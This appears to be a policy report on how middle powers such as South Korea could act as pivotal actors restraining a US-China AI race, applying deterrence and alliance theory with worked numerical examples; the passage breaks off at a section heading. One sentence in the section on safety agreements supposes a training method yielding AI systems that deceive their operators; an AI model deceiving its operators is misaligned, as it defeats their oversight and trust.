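# Pivotal actors and balancing strategies in multi-party AI arms races

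## What a pivotal actor is, and who the rivals in AI are

A pivotal actor, or pivot, is a state or company that has not committed itself to either of two rivals and whose support could change the outcome between them. Historians of diplomacy know the position from contests between great powers. In artificial intelligence (AI), the rivals are the United States and China and, within them, the companies that build the most advanced systems. Both countries rely on others for some of what AI requires, such as chips, chipmaking machines, energy, investment and customers. If the two are racing, a third party that both need might be able to hold them back by threatening to move its support from one to the other.

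South Korea comes close to that position. It is the world's second-largest producer of semiconductors, and *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) puts its projected share of the memory-chip market in 2025 at more than 60 per cent. More than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024. South Korea is also an American ally and part of the American system of export controls. When Washington restricted sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China in 2022, and tightened the rules in 2023, it threatened the factories that Samsung and SK Hynix run there. Seoul negotiated conditional waivers that let the two firms keep supplying those factories with American equipment without a licence for each shipment. The American executive could withdraw the waivers at its discretion, and in mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might.

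In all this Seoul was protecting its own firms, and it did not tell either power how to develop AI. A bolder South Korean government could let both powers know that its chip supplies might depend on their conduct, so that if one dropped safety limits to get ahead, the chips could go to its rival. That government would be using its position as a pivot. Political scientists call this strategy pivotal deterrence, which means restraining two rivals at once by keeping each unsure whether the pivot would help it, stay out or oppose it. The term is unrelated to "pivotal act", which in writing on AI safety means a single drastic step by whoever first controls powerful AI to stop anyone else from building a dangerous system.

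### Pivots, hedgers, neutrals, mediators and guarantors

Timothy Crawford set out the theory in his book *Pivotal Deterrence* (2003), about states that try to keep two others from fighting. Knopf's (2006) review of the book explains that, in Crawford's account, the pivot must have enough power to affect how a war between the two would end, and it influences them by threatening to change sides. Another review, also titled *Pivotal Deterrence* (2004), says the pivot aims to preserve the status quo against two adversaries who both want to change it and who each need the pivot's support or at least its neutrality. A contest in AI need not end in war, so here an actor has enough power to be a pivot if its support could decide whether a dash succeeds. A dash is one rival's attempt to gain a decisive lead by abandoning restraint or by attacking the other's effort.

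A hedger keeps ties with both rivals to limit its own losses whichever side wins, and does not try to influence what they do. The real South Korea is a hedger in this sense. Tran compares hedging to insurance. Adopting one power's technical standards or rebuilding a supply chain around it is expensive and hard to undo, so a government that cannot tell which side will win benefits from delaying the choice.

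A neutral promises both rivals that it will stay out whatever they do, so a rival planning a dash can ignore it. A mediator carries messages, proposes terms and helps two parties towards an agreement, and the worst it can threaten is to stop helping. Knopf distinguishes pivotal deterrence from mediation by its reliance on threats. A guarantor promises in advance to act against whoever breaks an agreement, or to defend a named party. If South Korea signed a treaty that obliged it to cut off chips to any power that exceeded an agreed limit on training, it would become a guarantor, and both powers would know what to expect, whereas the imagined government above leaves them uncertain about what it will do.

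These distinctions are less clear in practice. Tran argues that even Seoul's hedging changed the calculations of both the United States and China: too much American pressure might push South Korea towards Beijing, and too much Chinese pressure might speed up its compliance with American controls. Tran does not assume that Seoul intended these effects. A hedger can apparently restrain its larger partners somewhat without trying to, but it does not tell them which conduct in AI would make it withdraw its support.

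Other writers use similar terms more loosely, to include states that may be unable to change who wins. Tran's "technological swing states" are middle powers with technical capacity and room for manoeuvre. Of the three examples, South Korea hedges, Singapore picks partners issue by issue, and India tries to shape the terms in which governments discuss AI. The German Marshall Fund's *The Dawn of Pivotal Powers in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applies "pivotal powers" to India and Saudi Arabia, which are investing in AI and want a say in its rules.

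### Balance of power, balancing and bandwagoning

A balance of power exists when no state is strong enough to dominate the rest. According to balance-of-power theory, states tend to create one because each fears what a dominant state would do and there is no world government to protect it. They can do this by building up their own strength or by joining forces. For a third party, balancing means supporting the weaker or more threatened side so that no one dominates. Bandwagoning means joining the stronger side, for protection or for a share of the gains.

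Kenneth Waltz, who shaped the modern version of the theory, expected states to prefer the weaker side when they have a free choice, because the stronger side threatens them. Stephen Walt added that nearness, offensive weapons and apparent intentions also make a state threatening. The historical evidence for the theory is mixed. In ancient China, the other Warring States failed to hold back Qin, which conquered them all, and weak states beside a strong neighbour have often had little choice but to join it.

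In AI, a government is bandwagoning if it ties its data centres to American suppliers because it expects the United States to win. It is balancing if it sends engineers or chips to the trailing power because it fears what the leader would do with a monopoly. A consistent balancer has to change sides when the lead changes hands, which makes it a natural candidate for pivotal actor. But a balancer that quietly helps the trailing rival can still fail to deter anyone, because to deter, it has to make both rivals consider its next move before they act.

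### Race stability and crisis stability

A third party could steady a race in two senses, which nuclear strategists call crisis stability and arms race stability. Thomas Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that fear of an enemy's first strike can push a state to strike first in a crisis. Acton (2013) builds on this in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* to define both terms. A crisis is stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, an incentive to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to. An arms race is stable if neither side has an incentive to enlarge or improve its nuclear force out of fear that its opponent would gain by striking first in a future crisis.

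Acton regards the two as the same fear on different timescales, since a strike takes minutes or hours and a build-up takes years. Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba falls in between. Early in 1962 he learned that the Americans had examined a first-strike plan during the previous summer's Berlin crisis, and this partly prompted him to move existing missiles within range of the United States.

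Both ideas need adapting for AI. Race stability means that no rival gains by cutting safety to go faster, and crisis stability means that no rival gains by being the first to attack or sabotage another. One can fail without the other more easily than in Acton's pair, because a developer may hurry for profit or prestige without considering an attack.

Suppose each power threatens to sabotage any project of the other's that comes close to a decisive lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks) that this threat would prevent a race, because neither power would gain by cutting corners to reach a goal that the other would wreck. They expect the effect to fade as better algorithms and hardware make it possible to advance without large, visible data centres. The threat improves race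 stability but harms crisis stability, because it could also start a war. One power might wrongly believe that its opponent was training its most advanced system in a particular data centre, and might consider firing missiles at it to uphold deterrence, at the risk of nuclear escalation.

Fortifying the data centre would reverse this. A strike would be less likely to succeed, so striking first would be less tempting, but the owner could race ahead with less to fear. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller sees a related dilemma for the powers themselves, which cannot maximise both the protection that deters an attack and the vulnerability that reassures a rival.

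Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, who both contributed to that volume, disagree about which danger deserves more attention. Kreps worries most about a long period in which neither power knows what the other can do, and she concludes that a faster, more transparent race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because it leads companies and countries to skimp on safety and security, as he believes companies already do. A pivot that slowed both rivals would do what Brundage wants, but by Kreps's reasoning it might prolong the most dangerous period.

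### The rivals in late 2026

As of 30 July 2026, only the United States and China host companies that train frontier AI models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) bases this finding on published estimates of training compute and a definition of the frontier under California's Senate Bill 53. Treaty proposals also start with these two states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes them the initial members of its executive council and leaves room for other states with specific leverage over AI development.

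It is less certain that the United States and China are racing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a congressional commission's 2024 call for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. They doubt that China is talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. They also doubt that American policy is consistent, since Washington has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They worry that China will feel compelled to race if enough people insist that a race is under way.

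This matters for the idea of a pivot because a third party can only deter an actor that is tempted to dash. Mueller raises the possibility that China's leaders would be content to let the Americans develop the technology first, then copy what they can and put it to better use. In that case, a pivot's warnings about a dash would apply mainly to Washington, and it would be wrong to think of the pivot as restraining both racers, at least for now.

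Scholars also dispute how much power AGI would give its owner. James Fearon argues that AGI would not let its owner disarm a nuclear-armed rival or build a perfect defence against one, so it would give limited coercive power over the United States or China. Fearon may well be right, but Mueller answers doubts of this kind by arguing that leaders act on what they believe about AGI. A government that expects to lose everything will be hard to restrain even if it is mistaken.

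Companies are rivals too. Leading American developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and DeepSeek is a prominent Chinese one. Mueller describes China's AI enterprise as more centrally controlled than America's, and says the American government has only limited influence over its private firms. A laboratory in California may therefore cut short a safety test because of competition from another Californian laboratory. A state positioned between the United States and China would have little influence over that decision unless it controlled something both companies needed.

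Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, rejects the two-player picture. Turbov and colleagues analysed 1,041 policy documents from international bodies, including the United Nations, NATO and the African Union, and found that these bodies were converging on similar priorities for governing AI. Turbov credits ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, with more influence than its technology would suggest, because it engages Washington, Beijing and Delhi without adopting any one of their programmes. However, the evidence concerns written priorities and the power to convene, and neither would decide whether a dash succeeded. In this account, ASEAN looks more like a hedger with some of a mediator's skills than a pivotal actor.

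### Candidates for the middle

A middle power is a state with significant economic or technical strength that cannot match the United States or China in AI on its own. Several middle powers could in principle become pivotal actors, and so could a company.

| Candidates | Examples | What they bring | What limits their freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-supply states | South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands | Memory chips, advanced processors, chipmaking machines | Security ties to the United States |
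| States with capital and energy | Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates | Investment, electricity, sites for data centres | Need for imported advanced chips |
| Large markets | India, the European Union | Customers, skilled staff, rules on the use of AI | Trade and security ties to one or both rivals |
| Developers | A frontier company that two rivals both want on their side | Models, researchers, computing power | Home government, investors, suppliers |

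The chip-supply states control chokepoints, stages of the supply chain with so few suppliers that withholding the product hurts a rival. They also face the greatest risk. Rendall and colleagues point out that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, whose disputed status could bring the United States and China to war, and that an AI race would make such a war more likely. Large markets face less risk but also have less leverage. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* cites one critic, Leicht, who thinks that domestic regulation by such states never did much to constrain frontier development and that trying it now does harm.

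The rest of this report addresses two questions. Can a pivotal actor make a dash less attractive to both rivals, without making a first strike more attractive, by keeping them unsure of its support? And does the freedom to switch sides, which gives the actor its influence, also lose it the trust that treaties and safety agreements need?

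## The case for balancing between the rivals

People who favour balancing think a third party can restrain two rivals only while it is free to support either. Each rival then has to consider that racing ahead might turn the third party against it. A third party that commits to one rival can no longer threaten to withdraw its support, and has little left to offer the other. Hans Morgenthau and Henry Kissinger described versions of this idea for great-power diplomacy. Timothy Crawford later worked out when it should succeed and when it should fail.

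### The holder of the balance

In *Politics Among Nations* (1948), Morgenthau, a scholar who shaped American thinking about power politics after the Second World War, compared the balance of power to a pair of scales. The scales may hold only two alliances, or there may also be a "holder" of the balance, a state that belongs to neither alliance and puts its weight in the lighter scale. His main example of a holder was Britain.

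Morgenthau thought that a state holding the balance between two rivals had great influence. Both rivals want its support because that support decides the contest, so it can insist on terms that preserve the balance before it joins a side or endorses a peace settlement. It can also bargain for unrelated things that it wants for itself. A chip-producing state between two AI powers could similarly ask for a limit on the size of training runs or for a cut in tariffs, but only the limit would make the race safer.

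Kissinger put a version of the idea into practice as Richard Nixon's national security adviser and secretary of state. In the early 1970s, after the two communist powers had fallen out, the United States opened relations with China while pursuing détente, a relaxation of tensions, with the Soviet Union. The Diplomat's *Is Kissinger's Triangular Diplomacy the Answer to Sino-Russian Rapprochement* (2016) traces the doctrine through four of Kissinger's books, in which he argues, with little variation, that the United States should be closer to Moscow and to Beijing than either was to the other. Under that arrangement, both powers had something to lose by antagonising Washington and could not count on each other for help.

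Morgenthau's holder of the balance waits at a distance, whereas Kissinger's is deeply involved with both sides. Kissinger's version seems more useful for AI, because a country that sells nothing to either power has no trade to withdraw. Close relations also did not prevent confrontation. The Diplomat points out that during détente Nixon bombed Haiphong harbour in North Vietnam and ordered a nuclear alert to deter Soviet intervention in the 1973 Middle East war, and that the opening to China did not end American defence cooperation with Taiwan.

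Kissinger also thought that a balance of power was largely psychological. Rivals who perceive their power as equal will not test it, and they judge power by a state's will to act as well as its resources. A pivot's influence therefore depends on what the two rivals believe it would do. Hallenberg and Karlsson's *A new strategic triangle* quotes at length Kissinger's warning that the state in the middle must not seem to be "using" one contender against the other, because this exposes it to retaliation or blackmail. He preferred to rely on the hostility between China and the Soviet Union.

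Triangular diplomacy is weaker support for balancing in AI than it first appears. The United States was a superpower and a rival of the Soviet Union, not a third party of middling strength. It also sought its own advantage. Kissinger wrote that hostility between China and the Soviet Union served American purposes, whereas a pivot that wants to calm an AI race would want its rivals' hostility toward each other to fade. His experience suggests that a state in the middle can gain influence over both rivals, but not that it will use that influence to restrain them.

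### Crawford's pivotal deterrence

Crawford's theory deals directly with restraint. During the Cold War, as Knopf explains, strategists studied direct deterrence, in which a country tries to prevent an attack on itself, and extended deterrence, in which it tries to prevent an adversary from attacking someone else. Crawford added the case of a country that wants to stop two others from attacking each other. The United States has tried to prevent war between Greece and Turkey, India and Pakistan, and China and Taiwan. Crawford argued that in some disputes such a country would do better not to take a clear side, contrary to the usual advice that it must do so to have any influence over the outcome.

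His argument requires a pivot with enough weight to affect the outcome and two rivals that fear each other more than they fear the pivot. If they feared the pivot more, they would not want its help and might even join forces against it. A middle power such as the Netherlands probably meets the second condition more easily than a great power does, because neither Washington nor Beijing has much reason to fear it.

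The pivot then has two threats available, and which one it needs depends on what the rival expects. Suppose the rival wants to start a war but will do so only with the pivot's active support. The pivot can hold it back by threatening to stay neutral. If the rival is willing to fight as long as the pivot stays neutral, the pivot has to threaten to back the other side.

American policy towards Taiwan combines both threats. Washington warns China that American forces might defend Taiwan against an attack, and warns Taiwan that it might lose American protection if it declares independence. Either threat can undermine the other. A promise to defend Taiwan whatever it did might deter China, but it would also free Taiwan to provoke China. A promise to stay out in all circumstances would have the opposite effect.

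Crawford's solution is to keep both sides unsure, a policy called strategic ambiguity. China can then fear that the United States will intervene, while Taiwan fears that it will not. The pivot could instead announce that it will oppose whoever moves first. This clear commitment would also restrain both sides, but it would make the pivot a guarantor, which might then have to join a fight that one side had engineered. Ambiguity lets the pivot judge the circumstances before it commits. Knopf thinks the choice between ambiguity and clear commitment needs further research.

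Crawford expects the strategy to fail when either rival can find another useful ally, because a government that can replace the pivot's support has little reason to fear losing it. Knopf finds Crawford's four case studies convincing. The two successes are Bismarck's efforts to keep Austria and Russia at peace in the 1870s and American efforts to prevent a war over Cyprus in the 1960s. The two failures include Britain's attempt to restrain France and Germany in 1914. The cases show that the strategy has sometimes worked, but four chosen cases are not enough to show how often.

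Knopf mainly complains that the theory gives leaders little to do. Success depends almost entirely on the distribution of power and on who else is available as an ally, and a government can rarely change either during a crisis. For AI, this means a country would have to make itself hard to replace years before it needed the influence, perhaps by building up an industry that both powers rely on.

The review *Pivotal Deterrence* lists stricter conditions. The pivot must be at least as powerful as each rival, and it must believe that both would go to war if they were sure of its support. Taken literally, the first condition would exclude every middle power. A looser interpretation seems reasonable for AI, where a country with a small army may control a component that both sides need. The second condition is harder to relax. If only one rival is tempted to dash, as may be the case today, the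 pivot is practising ordinary deterrence.

### The threats in AI terms

Crawford wrote about wars, so applying the threats he describes to AI takes some extrapolation. A pivot in AI normally trades with both powers. Staying out of a dash would mean continuing that trade but refusing any extra help. Backing the dasher's opponent would mean cutting the dasher off and, if necessary, giving the opponent what the dasher has lost. The pivot could do this with any of six kinds of support.

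| Support | Staying out | Backing the opponent | How soon the dasher would feel a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and chipmaking machines | Deliver only what existing contracts require | Stop deliveries and offer them to the opponent | After months, because installed chips keep working |
| Compute sites | Refuse to host additional capacity | Close the dasher's data centres on the pivot's territory and host the opponent's | Within hours or days |
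| Capital | Decline new investments | Halt promised funding and invest in the opponent | After months, unless the dasher is short of cash |
| Talent | Offer no new visas or joint laboratories | End joint research and start it with the opponent | After months or years |
| Market access | Award no new public contracts | Exclude the dasher's AI services and buy the opponent's | After months, as revenue falls |
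| Diplomatic support | Abstain | Blame the dasher publicly and join sanctions against it | At once, but with little effect by itself |

A threat can reduce a dash's chance of success only if it takes effect before the dash is over. A government that expected to gain a decisive lead within six months could ignore a ban on new chipmaking machines, because their chips would arrive too late to matter, but not the closure of a foreign data centre where it was training its main system. Slower measures like the machine ban suit a long race, in which a power has to keep renewing its equipment and staff.

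Balancing in an AI race also raises a problem that Crawford did not have to face. Backing the victim of an attack may restore peace in a war, but sending chips to the dasher's opponent makes that opponent faster, and it may then drop its own safety limits to catch up. A pivot that wants slower and safer development should probably cut off the dasher and keep the supplies at home, transferring them to the opponent only if the cut-off alone is too weak.

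### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how uncertain the pivot's response can be while still deterring both rivals. Suppose rivals A and B each dash if they think their own chance of success is above 0.50. This rule is sensible when a rival would lose as much from a failed dash as it would gain from a successful one.

If the pivot stays out, A's dash would succeed with probability 0.60 and B's with 0.55. Both are above 0.50, so both rivals are tempted to dash, and a threat to stay neutral would not stop either. If the pivot opposes whoever dashes, A's chance falls to 0.30 and B's to 0.25.

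Now suppose that both rivals expect the pivot to see who dashed first, and think it will oppose that rival with probability *p* and otherwise stay out. Their chances are then

- for A: 0.60(1 − *p*) + 0.30*p* = 0.60 − 0.30*p*
- for B: 0.55(1 − *p*) + 0.25*p* = 0.55 − 0.30*p*

A's chance drops below 0.50 when *p* is above one third, and B's when *p* is above one sixth, so any *p* above one third deters both. When *p* is 0.40, for instance, A's chance is 0.48 and B's is 0.43.

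The most attractive feature of balancing is that the pivot can deter both rivals without promising to act. Cutting off a major customer is expensive, and rivals may doubt that a middle power would ever do it. In the example, they hold back even if they think it unlikely, as long as both believe the chance is better than one in three.

The example shows that a pivot can deter a dash without clearly promising to oppose it. It does not show that ambiguity is better than a clear promise, because opposition would deter even more strongly if it were certain. The pivot might want to avoid a promise because it could not keep it in every case, or because it did not want to decide in advance what would count as a dash.

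The threshold of one third is sensitive to the assumptions. If another supplier could offset half the damage from the pivot's opposition, A's chance against that opposition would be 0.45 instead of 0.30, and the probability of opposition would have to exceed two thirds to stop A. If the other supplier could offset more than two thirds of the damage, even certain opposition would not stop A. Both cases illustrate Crawford's point about alternative allies.

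The result also depends on how much each rival wants to win, and balancing works best on rivals that are tempted to dash but would not do so with a low chance of winning. A government that believed advanced AI would give its owner lasting dominance might dash with a 0.40 chance of winning, and the pivot would again have to oppose A with a probability above two thirds. If A would dash with any chance above 0.25, the pivot could not deter it.

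### When the pivot cannot see who moved first

So far in the example, the pivot has known which rival dashed. Suppose instead it learns only that a dash is under way and must choose between helping A, helping B and staying out. With the pivot's help, A's dash would succeed with probability 0.85 and B's with probability 0.80. Helping one rival means opposing the other, so the chances are as follows.

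| The pivot's choice | A's chance if A dashed | B's chance if B dashed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help A | 0.85 | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| Help B | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| Stay out | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1.15 |

To deter both rivals, the pivot would have to keep each rival's chance at or below 0.50, so the two chances could add up to at most 1.00. But they add up to at least 1.10 under each of the three options in the table. Choosing among the options at random doesn't help, because the sum is then a weighted average of those three sums. At least one rival will therefore always have a chance above 0.50.

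If the pivot tosses a coin between helping A and helping B, A's chance is 0.575 and B's is 0.525, so both dash. The pivot could lower A's chance to exactly 0.50 by helping A with probability 4/11 and B with probability 7/11, but B's chance would then be 0.60. Any change in these probabilities that lowers one rival's chance raises the other's by the same amount.

The sum exceeds 1.00 because moving first is an advantage. If the pivot helps A, A wins with probability 0.85 when A dashes first, and B's dash fails with probability 0.75 when B dashes first. Moving first therefore improves A's prospects by 0.10, which is the amount by which the sum exceeds 1.00. A pivot that cannot see who moved first can only change which rival is stronger. To remove the advantage of moving first, it has to make its support depend on who did so.

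Balancing therefore depends on seeing the first move. The pivot can leave the rivals unsure how it would respond, but both must expect it to know which of them dashed. An army crossing a border or a missile strike on a data centre is usually easy to see. But a rival that dashes by dropping safety tests inside a laboratory may show no outward sign for months, and the victim of a cyberattack may struggle to prove who was behind it. So a pivot is probably better at discouraging open attacks, which helps crisis stability, than at discouraging the secret haste that harms race stability.

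### Emboldening the favoured side

A pivot that puts pressure on one rival may encourage the other. Crawford's *Pivotal Deterrence and the Kosovo War* (Brookings, 2001) applies his theory to the conflict in Kosovo, then a province of Serbia. In October 1998 NATO threatened air strikes, and Serbia agreed to withdraw or stand down most of its forces in Kosovo. The ceasefire then depended on the Kosovo Liberation Army, the ethnic Albanian insurgents, refraining from provocations. NATO failed to deter them, and the ceasefire broke down. After Serbia rejected a settlement at talks in early 1999, NATO went to war with it.

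Crawford does not treat the KLA's conduct as morally equivalent to that of the Serbian forces, which had killed civilians and driven more than 200,000 people from their homes by October 1998. He criticizes American officials for placing all the responsibility on Belgrade and so ignoring half of their own problem. An insurgent group that sees a powerful alliance threatening only its enemy has good reason to think it can escalate safely. The KLA plausibly reasoned this way, though this is an inference from its conduct.

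In the worked example, favouritism could make A harder or even impossible to deter. Suppose the pivot can see who moved first, but A thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the pivot would help it even after a dash. The pivot would then have to oppose A with a probability of at least 50 per cent to deter it, up from about 33 per cent. If A puts the chance of help at 40 per cent, the pivot cannot deter it, because A's dash would succeed with probability 0.52 even if A expected opposition in the remaining 60 per cent of cases.

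Favouritism also frightens the other rival. Suppose B is convinced that A is about to dash and that the pivot would help A whoever moved first. If B waits, A's dash will fail with probability 0.15, so B does better by dashing first, which will succeed with probability 0.25. Apparent favouritism can therefore make moving first more attractive to both rivals.

This is a serious problem for any pivot that is also an ally of one rival. If Seoul publicly warned Beijing about unsafe AI development and said nothing to Washington, American officials could reasonably conclude that South Korea would never cut them off. South Korea could reduce the problem by giving both governments the same warning about the same conduct, in private if necessary so that neither lost face. It would also need to show occasionally that it was willing to refuse the United States something important. A balancer can help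 the weaker side without emboldening it if the help depends on that side's restraint.

### Manoeuvring the other side into the blame

The more the pivot's support depends on who started a conflict, the more each rival gains by making the other appear to have started it. Knopf reports that in Crawford's own cases, pivotal deterrence sometimes encouraged a "blame game", in which each side tried to provoke the other into escalating so that the pivot would hold the other responsible and refuse to support it. Kosovo had an element of this too, since Crawford says the KLA intended its insurgency to provoke Serbian repression.

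Later work on nuclear crises also gives the third party a central place. Moeed Yusuf's theory of "brokered bargaining" builds on Crawford's framework. South Asian Voices' *Maintaining Nuclear Peace Through Third Parties* describes it as crisis management between two regional nuclear rivals, led by a third party. When a third party has that much influence, the rivals have a reason to direct some of their moves at it.

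In an AI race, a government would have many ways to shift the blame for escalating onto its rival. It could leak intelligence, true or not, about its rival's secret training programme and present its own acceleration as a response. It could also take a series of small steps, none of which looked like a dash, until its rival reacted with a large one. Governments and companies already justify speed by pointing to what their competitors might be doing, so a pivot would constantly hear such claims and have to decide which to believe.

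In the worked example, suppose the pivot always opposes whichever rival it thinks moved first, so it helps the dasher whenever it is wrong. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, A's dash succeeds with probability 0.355 and A holds back. If A can obscure who moved first so that the pivot is right only 60 per cent of the time, A's chance rises to 0.52 and a dash becomes worthwhile. To deter A, the pivot has to be right about 64 per cent of the time. That is far from perfect but well above guessing, and A can work to reduce the pivot's accuracy.

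The blame game also moderates the rivals' behavior. A rival that wants to look like the victim cannot dash openly, and it may have to accept inspections or keep to announced limits to be believed. The pivot gains if a rival must be restrained in practice to look innocent, but loses if staging a provocation or hiding a dash is easier. A would-be pivot therefore has a strong reason to gather its own evidence about both rivals' AI projects before a crisis, because during one, most of what it hears will come from governments that want its support.

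## The case that flexibility destroys trust

A pivot can judge two AI projects only if their owners let it inspect them, and critics of balancing doubt that an owner would show much to an actor that might join the other side. No world government enforces agreements between states, so each party keeps its word largely because it expects the others to keep theirs. *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) lists this expectation among the conditions that make cooperation more likely between states that fear each other. An actor that profits from being able to leave an agreement weakens this expectation, even if it never leaves.

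### Abandonment and entrapment

Formal allies also worry about each other's loyalty. Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) describes two fears a state faces when deciding whether to support an ally. One is abandonment, when the ally leaves or fails to help. The other is entrapment, when the ally drags the state into a conflict it does not want. Easing one fear tends to worsen the other. A state that backs its ally without reservation gives the ally less reason to leave but more reason to take risks.

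Snyder connected this to a second choice, between firmness and conciliation towards the opponent. Firmness reassures the ally but may provoke the opponent, while conciliation may calm the opponent but lead the ally to suspect a deal at its expense. South Korea faces both choices over export controls. If Seoul backed every American restriction, it could lose its Chinese sales in a dispute it did not start. If it resisted them all, Washington might withdraw the waivers that keep Korean factories in China running.

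A pivot that promises nothing avoids entrapment but leaves both rivals fearing abandonment. They will probably stockpile chips, pay for factories at home and look for other suppliers. These precautions make the pivot easier to replace and so reduce its influence. They could also speed up the race, because a government that expects to lose a supplier within a year has a reason to train its largest system before then.

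Snyder thought the dilemma was more severe in a world of several great powers, such as Europe between 1904 and 1914, than in a world of two. He thought NATO members quarreled persistently during the Cold War largely because the dilemma was weak there. If he was right, committed allies of Washington or Beijing may have fairly little to fear from each other today, and a pivot would introduce an anxiety that firm blocs mostly avoid.

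### Tying hands and sinking costs

A government can calm such fears by tying its hands or sinking costs, two methods James Fearon (1997) described in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*. Leaders tie their hands when they arrange to suffer later if they fail to follow through, for instance by making a public pledge that voters will hold them to. They sink costs when they spend money at the start, for instance by mobilising troops. That money is gone whatever they do next, so spending it does not make backing down any more damaging, but it is persuasive because a government that cared little would not have spent it.

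A parliament could tie a government's hands with a law that stopped chip exports to any power that broke an AI safety treaty, if repealing the law would bring down the government. A government could sink costs by rebuilding its data centres to replace one power's equipment with the other's. Some measures both tie hands and sink costs. Lisa Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applied Fearon's distinction to international organisations, which may influence states by creating commitments or by serving as costly signals.

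In Fearon's model, leaders who tie their hands or sink costs never bluff, so they respond if an opponent challenges them. Leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war than sinking costs.

A pivot has reason to avoid both methods, because a penalty for leaving one rival would make its threat to leave less believable, and a large investment on one side would reveal its preference. But without either, the rivals have little reason to believe its assurances. If Seoul told Washington that it would never pass American secrets to Beijing, American officials would know that a government planning to pass them on would say the same thing.

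### How an outside option undoes an agreement

Game theorists study promises without an enforcer by supposing that the parties meet again and again. Suppose two rivals agree to respect safety limits, and each can keep the agreement or cheat in every round. Three payoffs matter:

- *c* is what a party earns in each round while both cooperate.
- *d* is what it earns in the round when it cheats and the other does not.
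- *p* is what it earns in every later round, once the other has discovered the cheating and stopped cooperating for good.

Both parties are tempted to cheat, but the aftermath is worse than cooperation, so *d* > *c* > *p*. Let *w*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a party gives to the next round compared with this one. A patient government has a high *w*, while one that expects the race to end next year has a low *w* because there may be no later rounds in which to punish it.

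A party that always cooperates earns *c* + *wc* + *w*²*c* and so on, which adds up to *c*/(1 − *w*). A party that cheats now earns *d* once and *p* in every later round, which adds up to *d* + *wp*/(1 − *w*). Cooperation is worth keeping if

*c*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *d* + *wp*/(1 − *w*).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *w*) and rearranging gives

*w* ≥ (*d* − *c*)/(*d* − *p*).

With *d* = 5, *c* = 3 and *p* = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.50. If a cheat can turn to a pivot that sells it chips or hosts its computers, and so earns 2 after discovery instead of 1, the threshold rises to 2/3, or about 0.67. What a party can still get after leaving an agreement or being expelled from it is called its outside option. If that outside option is worth 3, a cheat loses nothing by being caught, the threshold is 1, and cooperation fails for any party that values the future even slightly less than the present.

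For a party with a weight of 0.60, cooperation is worth 7.5 in total. Cheating is worth 6.5 without the outside option and 8 when the option yields 2, so this option makes cheating the better choice. A pivot's reputation for taking customers from either side is enough to tempt this party to cheat, even if the pivot does not want the agreement to fail.

A pivot can also weaken an agreement that it has joined. Suppose it has a probability *q* of leaving in each round for reasons unrelated to its partner's conduct, after which the partner earns *p* in every round. The partner should then cooperate only if *w*(1 − *q*), not just *w*, reaches the threshold. If *w* is 0.60 and *q* is 0.20, the product is 0.48, just below the original threshold of 0.50. The partner therefore does better by cheating, although it would have cooperated with a member that was sure to stay.

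Secrecy makes both problems worse. If cheating goes unnoticed for two rounds instead of one, *w*² has to reach the threshold, so the party needs a weight of about 0.71 without an outside option and 0.82 with one worth 2. A developer that can hide a breach of its safety limits for months is in roughly this position.

The formula leaves out what the victim of cheating loses. A pivot may also reduce that loss, because the victim can turn to it for help, and Jervis found cooperation more likely when states lose less by being exploited. A cautious government might sign an AI treaty only because it could turn to the pivot if its rival cheated. A pivot can therefore make an agreement easier to enter by helping victims, although it makes the agreement harder to maintain if it helps cheats. The critics' case is strongest against a pivot that would sell to either.

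### What safety agreements ask members to share

Under an AI safety agreement, members would share information as well as restrain themselves. A laboratory that has explained how it guards its models cannot take that information back if it loses faith in another member, whereas a chip supplier that loses faith in a customer can cancel the next delivery.

Suppose the United States is considering sharing such details with South Korea and thinks Seoul will later side with China with probability *q*. Sharing brings Washington a benefit *b* if Seoul stays and a loss *l* if it switches. Sharing therefore has a positive expected value only if (1 − *q*)*b* is greater than *ql*, which means *q* must be below *b*/(*b* + *l*). If the loss would be four times the benefit, Washington should refuse if it estimates the chance of a switch at 20 per cent or more. The chance may be well below that for a firm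 ally, but a pivot that wants both rivals to take its threats seriously may struggle to keep it that low.

The ratio of loss to benefit from sharing depends on the information. Security details are probably the most dangerous to share, because the other power's spies would learn where to look for weaknesses. Inspection access reveals how large a project is, how quickly it is advancing and perhaps where its main computers are. Someone hostile could use those facts to plan sabotage, so a careless inspector could harm crisis stability while trying to improve race stability.

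Developers have reason to share some safety test results with rivals and withhold others. A full report on a model's abilities would help a rival measure the gap between them and might suggest how to close it. But if a developer finds that a training method produces systems that deceive their operators, it may want every competitor to know, because an accident in a rival's laboratory could harm it too. Members could therefore keep sending a pivot such warnings while withholding security details and inspection access. The pivot would learn about shared dangers but have little basis for judging who was keeping the agreement.

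Military alliances offer some related evidence. Philip Leppo's *Crafting Commitment* found that an ally's unreliability reduced trust and strengthened Korean citizens' desire for less military integration with it. Public opinion on shared commands is only loosely comparable to a laboratory's decision to open its test logs, but both concern how much access people will give a partner they doubt.

### How often allies keep their word

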